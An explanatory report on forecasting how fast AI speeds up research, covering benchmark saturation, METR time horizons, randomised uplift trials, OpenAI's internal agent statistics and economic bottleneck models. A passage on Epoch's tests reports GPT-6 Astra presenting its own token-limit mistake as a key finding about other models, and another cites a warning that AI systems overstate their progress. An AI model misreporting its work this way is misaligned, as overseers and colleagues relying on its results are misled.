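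### When GeneBench-Pro might be saturated

OpenAI made a much shorter-range forecast in June 2026 that GeneBench-Pro, its test of genetic data analysis, "may be saturated by the end of the year" at the current pace. It didn't define saturation or show a calculation. This report uses 90% as the threshold.

According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, scored below 5% when work on the original GeneBench began, and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro scored 31.5% in June 2026. If GPT-5 scored exactly 5%, the best score rose by about 2.5 points a month over the nearly 11 months between those dates. If it kept rising at that rate, it would gain the 58.5 points needed to reach 90% in another 24 months, in June 2028.

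If the score follows an S-curve, its log-odds rose from −2.94 to −0.78, or about 0.20 a month. At that rate, they will reach 2.20, equivalent to a score of 90%, in another 15 months, in September 2027. This assumes that the starting score, given as "below 5%", was 5%. If it was 1%, the log-odds started at −4.60 and rose by about 0.36 a month, and the curve reaches 90% in March 2027, six months earlier.

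None of these dates falls in 2026. OpenAI's forecast fits better if the score keeps multiplying at the same rate. The score rose 6.3-fold in just under 11 months, and at that rate it would reach 90% in early January 2027. It would pass 100% less than three weeks later, so growth must slow as the score nears 100%. OpenAI may instead have had a threshold below 90% in mind.

The two starting scores are also not comparable, because they come from different versions of the test. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 33.2% on Li and Ho's original GeneBench but 20.5% on GeneBench-Pro. If GeneBench-Pro is harder for GPT-5 by the same amount in log-odds, a score of 5% on the original would correspond to about 2.7% on GeneBench-Pro, and the S-curve would reach 90% in June 2027. GPT-5's score also doesn't appear to come from the Pro version of the model, which typically scores higher than the standard one.

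Li and Ho's own results on GeneBench-Pro allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 4.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7%. The Pro versions of the same models scored 8.5% and 31.5%. The table shows how much the extrapolated date depends on these choices.

| Scores used | Assumed trend | Date at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 31.5% | Constant multiplication | January 2027 |
| 1% to 31.5% | S-curve | March 2027 |
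| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | S-curve | April 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | S-curve | July 2027 |
| 5% to 31.5% | S-curve | September 2027 |
| 5% to 31.5% | Straight line | June 2028 |

Even the fairer comparison depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 8.9% and 12.0%, so more than half of the rise in log-odds from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol came after GPT-5.5.

The next result was well below this trend. On the September edition of the test, OpenAI reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra. If the log-odds had kept rising as they did from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the best score would have been about 48% by then. Instead they rose by about 0.10 a month, and at that pace a model would not reach 90% until late 2028. A single step, large or small, is a poor basis for a forecast, but this one makes saturation by the end of 2026 unlikely.

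Fitting an S-curve also means assuming that models will come to solve the remaining problems in the same way as the earlier ones. The share of problems that a model solves at least half the time rose from 1.6% for GPT-5.2 to 30.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol failed every attempt on 59 of the 129 problems. Even a model that always solved the other 70 would need to pass nearly four-fifths of its attempts on those 59 to average 90%. If some of the 59 have wrong answer keys, a model that answers correctly may never reach that average.

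### How filtering distorts the trend

Adversarial filtering can make early progress look faster than the underlying gain in ability. The biochemistry laboratory's filtered test keeps only the 40 of 100 questions that model A got wrong, so A scores 0% on it.

Model B comes out six months later and also answers 60 of the original 100 questions correctly, but 15 of those are questions that A got wrong. On the filtered test, B scores 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. A forecaster who didn't know about the filtering would see a huge improvement in half a year, even though B is no better overall and just gets different questions wrong.

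Suppose that model C really is better and answers 70 of the original questions, including 20 of the 40 that remain, which gives it 50% on the filtered test. This real improvement from B to C adds 12.5 points, a third of what the filtering added between A and B. A curve fitted to A and B would predict saturation much too early.

Some of this rebound can occur even if model A retakes the test, because a model that answers a question correctly half the time may fail it during filtering and pass it later. Running the filter model several times on each question reduces this effect but doesn't remove the difference between models.

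GeneBench-Pro may have this problem, because OpenAI filtered it with GPT models. Li and Ho describe repeatedly running models on a draft, studying where the models failed and revising the draft. If GPT-5.5 was one of those models, its 12.0% score is lower than it would have been on unfiltered problems of the same kind, and part of the jump to GPT-5.6 Sol's 28.7% is a rebound from the filtering. The rebound would be smaller if OpenAI also filtered with Sol or an early version of it.

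Filtered scores also understate how well models handle ordinary work, so a forecaster who predicts too early a date for a benchmark score can still predict too late a date for when models can do that work. Fitting the trend only to models that played no part in choosing the questions would help with the first error. To address the second, benchmark designers could keep a random sample of the original questions and report scores on it separately.

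### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single test eventually saturates, so Epoch AI combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score. In simplified form, the index assumes that a model's log-odds on a benchmark depend on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a × (ability − difficulty)

The parameter *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all these values together from a large table of scores. This lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test, if other models' scores link their tests, and add harder benchmarks as older ones saturate.

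The best ECI score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, around 90% faster than before. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), a gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in 13 months, which is about the same rate.

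The ECI has no maximum, so forecasters can extend a straight line without reaching a ceiling at 100%. But they can't tell what the best model will be able to do in mid-2027 just from a prediction that it will score 180. To predict when models will reach a given score on GeneBench-Pro, forecasters would have to estimate that benchmark's difficulty on the ECI scale from the same few scores.

### METR's time horizons

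METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR gives the model many tasks of known length and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The horizontal axis shows task length, on a scale where each step doubles it, and the curve falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

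GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes and GPT-5 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 320 minutes. Most of these values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected its method and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

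Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters usually quote a doubling time. METR's January table gives three, depending on the first year included. The last column shows when each trend, starting from Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon, would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| First year included | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
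| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The choice of starting year moves the forecast by 17 months. METR's 20% correction would delay it by only about a month on the fastest trend and two months on the slowest. A later start gives more weight to current training methods, but it leaves fewer models to fit, so one unusually good release can change the slope. The 2019 start has more data but assumes that progress didn't speed up.

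Later estimates are closer to the middle figure. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, for the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic gives roughly four months. These estimates use different data, so they don't prove that the 89-day trend was wrong, but a forecaster would need a good reason to prefer that trend.

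In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too long for the model as well as enough that it can do. If a set had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one more success would raise the pass rate on them by 20 percentage points and could move the estimated horizon by many hours.

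Longer tasks would fix this, but they are slow and expensive to make. METR also needs to know how long each one takes a skilled person. For a one-month task, timing even three people would take three months of expert work.

### How well these scales apply to laboratory science

METR's tasks consist largely of software work, and the ECI relies heavily on benchmarks in software and mathematics. Both can predict progress in other sciences only if models improve there at a similar rate. OpenAI's results for GeneBench-Pro give some reason to doubt that they do. OpenAI notes that its models led open-source models such as GLM 5.2 on this benchmark by much more than coding scores would suggest. A forecaster who estimated GLM 5.2's ability in genetics from its coding scores would have overestimated it.

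A rise in a general index can come mostly from the subjects it covers best, because a model may not improve equally in every subject. GPT-6 Astra gained much more on command-line science tasks than on the biology tests.

Epoch AI considers software an unusually favourable case because programmers can check most code quickly, mistakes usually have minor consequences, and developers can generate plenty of training data without physical experiments. It rates reliability and the supply of specialist data as serious obstacles for tools that predict how molecules behave. Their errors have major consequences and are hard to detect, and new data require laboratory work.

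Time horizons also leave out waiting time. A cell culture that grows for nine weeks may take a technician only two hours to set up, so it counts as a two-hour task. An agent with a one-month horizon would still have to wait nine weeks for the result.

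## Experiments and records of AI use in research

A randomised trial measures uplift directly by assigning participants at random to work with or without AI, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. Such trials take months, and developers have usually replaced the models by the time the results come out.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI could teach novices practical skills, including some that people might misuse. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five biology tasks, such as measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and keeping cells alive. The paper describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

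The team gave 77 of the participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught the participants the procedures, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

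The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6 (95% confidence interval).

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it can't rule out a substantial benefit.

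The results on partial progress were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just misses statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pools the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval: 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices would complete a task without AI, about 28% would complete it with AI (95% interval: 15% to 52%).

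The team had picked the models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, including ProtocolQA, which Epoch AI also used in its projections for 2030. Hong and colleagues suggest that such scores overestimate the help a novice gets because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right materials.

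Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. During the trial, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

A trained scientist would catch many of the errors that misled these novices, so the trial is weak evidence about AI's effect on professional research. The models are also old. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only after six weeks. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

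### Trials with software developers

In METR's best-known trial, from early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown was surprising because models were improving on coding benchmarks. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real tasks from open-source projects. It checked the agent's code with the tests that human developers had written for each task, and also assessed whether the code as a whole was good enough to use. Code that passes every test may still be badly organised or lack documentation, so a developer has to spend time fixing it. A benchmark that only runs the tests counts such code as a complete success.

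Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* reports that METR later began a follow-up with newer models, but more participants dropped out because they did not want to work without AI. Such dropouts can bias the result. For example, if AI makes five developers 50% faster and another five 10% faster, the average is 30%. If three of the first five refuse to take part, the average among the remaining seven falls to about 21%.

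The dropouts are a sign that developers value the newer tools highly. But the first trial showed that developers can be wrong about how much time AI saves them. The 19% slowdown it measured applies to early-2025 models and is a poor estimate for current ones, yet the follow-up doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

Researchers can test a new model much faster by giving it a piece of real research and asking specialists to judge the result. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes this approach. Evaluators use a few long, messy tasks, read the agent's logs, and often have to intervene. This approach avoids some failures that have little to do with ability, such as an agent getting stuck on a CAPTCHA, but the samples are very small.

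*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on two research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

Two failures are weak evidence about the agents' general success rate, since an agent that succeeds half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time. The original authors may also have judged the results against their own approach.

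The records of the runs are more informative than the count because they show which parts of the work the agents could do. The agents could build and run the experiments, which is roughly what many benchmarks for AI research test, but they could not turn them into research that the specialists accepted. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents such work as a way to find the remaining obstacles to automated research.

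*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that they have never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of its improvement, even though they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. If the human technique raised a model's score from 50% to 60%, the agents' best one would raise it to 51.5%.

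This measure is less subjective than a specialist's judgment, but it covers only one technique, and agents might do better or worse on others. Owen and Bye also warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", so a laboratory that relied on an agent's own account could overestimate its progress.

People have used AI to enter a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, two contributions from AI systems cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library, and the other merged two operations on the graphics chip. Muon, a new optimisation method that people invented, gave a 21% speedup, equal to about 20 separate gains of 1%.

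Small gains can still add up if agents find them with few resources. But both AI contributions used standard techniques that work on many programs, and any one program can be improved this way only a limited number of times.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, from February 2026, researcher Anson Ho gave the best agents of the time some tasks from his regular work. The agents failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

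Epoch then ran a larger and more systematic version of the exercise in October, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, averaging 65% of the rubric items. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

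A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, because the remaining items may be the hardest. The models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

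The pilot's conclusion would have misled an employee who read it without checking the settings. Finding the mistake and repeating the experiment could take longer than designing it properly. Epoch's scores don't include the time staff would need for such repairs, so they can't show whether imperfect drafts save work.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of the six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the best model in the world for scientists and reports that it scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science. So a large gain on a science benchmark was not enough to make the model an acceptable substitute for a researcher at Epoch.

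The selection of tasks makes the result look slightly worse for AI than it is. Before the October test, Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch has since partly automated that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the test no matter how much of the work they take over.

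The graders are also judging work in their own house style, and Epoch's work is mostly desk research about AI. The result is strong evidence that current models can't replace Epoch's staff on these tasks, but weak evidence about how models would perform in a chemistry laboratory.

Progress is easier to see on a test of paid freelance work, which includes data analysis but mostly isn't research. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the increase may come from better software around the models. Higher benchmark scores went together with better results on real projects here, but Fable 5 still fell short of the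 professional on more than four in five projects.

### Case studies and counts of output

In November 2025, OpenAI published case studies of scientists who had used GPT-5 in their research. A case study can show exactly how a model contributed to a proof or an analysis, and a specialist can check the result. Readers can't tell from case studies how often such help is available, because scientists may leave out failed attempts. The examples are also dated, because several newer models have since surpassed GPT-5.

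Counts of what people produce include failures as well as successes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the upper end, that is more than twice as much activity per release as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

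A forecaster who measured only coding activity would therefore have greatly overestimated the gain. A release is more like a finished scientific result than coding activity is, and downloads show whether other people find it useful. Software developers also avoid some delays common in science, such as waiting for an experiment, so the gap between activity and output could be larger in a laboratory.

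Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports Tara Abrishami's finding that 17% of biology preprints (papers released before peer review) acknowledge the use of language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. The true share is probably higher, because some authors don't mention the AI they used. But an acknowledgement could refer to a major analysis or to help with the grammar of one paragraph.

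Other studies look for traces of AI in the text of papers. One study that Iyer cites examined 15 million biomedical abstracts and found 379 words, such as "delves", that became much more common in 2024. Another estimated that language models were used in about 10% of papers across 300 journals. Both concern writing, which Iyer thinks AI speeds up without improving the underlying research.

Faster writing makes the number of papers a worse measure of acceleration, because a laboratory can split the same results into more papers. To detect acceleration, a study would have to count results that other laboratories can reproduce, which takes years.

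### OpenAI's measurements of its own agents

AI companies can observe both how researchers use AI and what results, because they employ the researchers, build the agents and keep the records. By September 2026, OpenAI had reached its first goal by its own measurements, an automated research intern that can do some tasks that take a few days, under human direction.

OpenAI's next set of figures, published on 18 November, shows how much that definition leaves open. OpenAI estimates how long each delegated task would have taken a person and whether the agent completed it on its own:

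| Estimated human time | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents still failed to complete about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. That is compatible with OpenAI's claim about its research intern, because the definition allows human direction and doesn't specify a success rate. A forecaster would be badly wrong to read "tasks of a few days" as meaning that agents reliably do several days' work alone.

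Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of assignments to launch them and 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

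OpenAI acknowledges that the improvement since March may come partly from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For example, agents that complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks would have an overall success rate of 30% if monitoring made up 10% of their tasks and coding the rest. If monitoring grew to 40%, that rate would rise to 47% without any improvement in the agents. If researchers give better agents harder problems, the success rate can instead understate their improvement.

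### Real tasks compared with METR's time horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's time horizons, and argues that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He finds that the time horizon at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

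OpenAI's four figures allow a rough check at 50% success, assuming that the two groups of tasks take three and six hours on average and that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles. In October, the log-odds were −0.16 at three hours and −0.62 at six, so a line through those points reaches zero, or 50% success, at about 2.4 hours. The same calculation gives about 0.9 hours for March.

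The 2.4 hours is far below METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May. But a rise from 0.9 to 2.4 hours in seven months means a doubling about every five months, not much slower than the roughly four months in recent estimates based on benchmarks. On this calculation, the benchmark trend would have overstated how much agents could do at OpenAI but been fairly accurate about how fast they were improving. Naam's 80% threshold gives a less favourable result for the trend as well.

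Each line is based on only two points, the March figure lies outside the range of tasks that OpenAI reported, and changes in delegation could explain some of the growth. The calculation shows that METR's horizons don't transfer directly to everyday research, but it is too rough to predict when agents will do a week of such work alone.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use and value agents

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. Infobae reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

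These figures measure an input to research, which can grow without producing more results. An agent that succeeds on its fifth try uses about five times as much computing power as one that succeeds on its first, but the researcher ends up with the same result. Researchers may also start more speculative experiments when each attempt takes little of their own time, and many of those experiments will produce nothing useful.

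OpenAI also asked 101 researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as much as the full team without agents, then agents make each remaining person 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as productive. That assumes output is proportional to staff. The last people to join a team often add less than the first, which would make the implied gain smaller. The answers are also opinions about a hypothetical trade, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI saved them time at all. OpenAI's researchers, though, have much better agents and use them every day.

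In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. This is good evidence that researchers find the new models useful, but the poll was small. It also compared AI with an engineer rather than a senior scientist, and an engineer's work overlaps more with what agents do well.

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all of the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited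 people with every idea they named for both models.

People may remember their own part in a conversation better than the AI's, and OpenAI has an interest in showing progress, so these accounts could understate or overstate what the AI contributed. The accounts agree with the independent tests, in which agents carried out experiments well but had trouble finding new methods. Some researchers also complained that agents lack judgement and produce sloppy work that needs close checking. One had no confidence that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas for long.

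### Whether AI research itself has sped up

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with AI researchers about benchmarks for engineering tasks. Most predicted that AI research would speed up significantly once models could solve the tests that existed then. Models have since come close to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests from that year. Faster work inside a company should eventually produce better models sooner, so the prediction can now be compared with the pace of progress.

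Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index give little sign of a jump in the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, while Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, so the 2.4-point gap could be due to the method. Even if the gap is real, OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, far from double.

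Agents could have had an effect even though the rise is steady. Improvements may have become harder to find, in which case progress might have slowed without AI. Any effect would also take time to appear, because an idea tested with agents in October will reach the public only in a later model. Most of the growth in agent use came after May 2026, too late to influence many of the models behind these figures much.

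Anthropic reports a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to a September company post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models as raters. If those models overstate Claude's role, the reported share will be too high. The trend could also be wrong if the company changed the rating model between February and August.

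Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Even if the work that Claude leads took no human time, the same staff could do at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work in the same proportions. Claude's share could therefore keep rising for some time before a doubling became possible. Naam notes that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI, which makes its figures harder to check.

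*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the figures that outsiders most need from AI companies. These include the growth of each company's algorithmic efficiency (how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls) and how much of its research budget goes to people, data, experiments and running agents. The list also includes direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced. Without the budget figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company sped up because its agents improved or because it bought more computers.

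## Economic models of research and its bottlenecks

A benchmark may show that AI can do some research tasks very quickly. To estimate how much this speeds up a whole project, economists treat research as a set of tasks and work out how much the slow ones limit the project's overall speed.

### The basic limit

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share s of it k times as fast. That share now takes s/k, while the rest still takes 1 − s. The project as a whole therefore speeds up by a factor of

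1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes the tasks that take up a share s of research time k times faster, the overall speedup stays below 1/(1 − s), however large k becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much faster a program will run if only part of it improves.

Suppose our biochemistry laboratory has a 20-month project that is 50% thinking (reading, planning, analysis and writing), 30% laboratory work and 20% waiting for cells to grow. The stages follow one another, and nobody can shorten the waiting. The table shows how many months each part takes.

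| Change | Thinking | Laboratory work | Waiting | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 0.1 | 6 | 4 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| Laboratory work also 25 times as fast | 0.1 | 0.24 | 4 | 4.34 | 4.6 |

After both changes, waiting takes up 92% of the project. Making the thinking 1,000 times as fast would save less than three more days. Halving the waiting would save two months and raise the speed-up to about 8.5.

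These figures are for the duration of one project, and a laboratory's output can grow by more. If staff can always work on other projects while cells grow, their own time limits how many projects they finish. Staff time per project falls from 16 months to 0.34 months, so they could in principle complete 47 times as many projects a year. This would require enough incubators, enough good ideas, and projects that don't depend on each other's results. If each project builds on the last, progress is still only 4.6 times as fast.

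### Where the factors of 100 and 25 come from

The two factors in the example come from *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025). The team collected 20 speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or above 10 for physical tasks, and either below 3 or above 50 for cognitive tasks. The team estimated from the lower group that current AI could roughly double the speed of both kinds of work. It used the upper group to estimate that future AI with little or no supervision might speed up cognitive tasks by a factor of at most 100 and physical tasks by at most 25.

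Hebenstreit and colleagues call these upper values conservative because some publications reported larger ones. But the larger figures come from narrow tasks or favourable set-ups. One system wrote encyclopedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors reported taking 10 to 40 hours. Another completed computer-based biomedical studies in about 8 hours, where people usually need 7 to 14 weeks. The reported speed-up of 150 to 300 times includes every hour of those weeks, even nights. With 40-hour working weeks, it would be 35 to 70 times.

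The figures for physical work often measure how many experiments a machine can run at once. An automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a chemist would run at half a day each. It handled 16 samples in parallel, which helps much less if the chemist needs one result before planning the next experiment. Hebenstreit and colleagues distinguish between running more experiments in parallel and getting each result sooner, and ask for clearer reporting of the difference.

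The team's own example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of laboratory work and 3 months of biological waiting. With the upper values, it would take

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

which is ten times as fast. With the doubling that the team expects from current AI, it would take 19.5 months, or 1.8 times as fast. The tenfold result depends on waiting taking up only 8% of the original project.

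That share is probably too low, because Hebenstreit and colleagues count ethics approval and publication as cognitive work. They cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, but reviewers spend about six hours on each review per round. Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. AI can speed up the reading, but most of the delay will remain unless journals and committees change how they work. If 6 of the 24 cognitive months were such waiting, the project would take about 9.5 months, and the speed-up would fall from 10 to 3.8.

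The team also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare the upper values with projects they had led. Nearly all thought the values were much too high for generating hypotheses and for designing and running experiments. They found large gains more plausible for ethics approval and for preparing and publishing papers. All eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. One pointed out that drawing blood from 200 people takes a fixed amount of time. Other bottlenecks in the literature include the high cost of automated laboratories and the shortage of published negative results, which AI models need as data.

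The sample of eight people is small, and Hebenstreit and colleagues assume that scientists keep using today's methods. A simulation accurate enough to replace a cell experiment would eliminate the wait for cells to grow, so their tenfold speed-up is not an upper limit on what AI could do for biology.

### A model with a research budget

Laboratories can also move money from tasks that AI has made cheap to tasks that remain slow. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, an economics paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, includes this possibility. In his model, Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer. It improves at the rate

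Ż = ζ · Z^φ · [ ∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

Here r(j) is the output of task j, and the square brackets contain a kind of average over all tasks. The number θ sets how strongly the weakest tasks pull that average down. ζ is a constant, and φ describes whether progress gets easier or harder as the field advances.

If θ were 1, the formula would give an ordinary average, and excellent work on one task could make up for poor work on another. At θ = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, in which low values dominate. If two tasks each have an output of 1 and AI raises one to 100, the ordinary average rises to 50.5 but the harmonic mean only to 1.98.

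People can do every task in the model, and machines can do some. "Machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and θ.

Suppose that machines account for a share s of the research budget and become λ times as productive. Progress initially speeds up by a factor of

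η = [ 1 − s(1 − λ^(−b)) ]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Jones sets s at one third because wages make up about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD data. With θ = −1, b is 1/2, and infinitely productive machines would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.25. Machines 100 times as productive would speed it up by a factor of 2.04.

Amdahl's law would give a maximum of 1.5 for the same share. Jones's figure is the square of this because the machine tasks no longer slow the work, and the laboratory can also spend the third of its budget that they used to cost on more people for the remaining tasks.

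Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over work that people do now. The table shows the results for θ = −1, assuming that machines currently do half of all tasks. The figure for 50% comes from applying Jones's formula, and he reports the others.

| What changes | Speed-up of progress |
|---|---|
| AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the current machine tasks | 1.44 |
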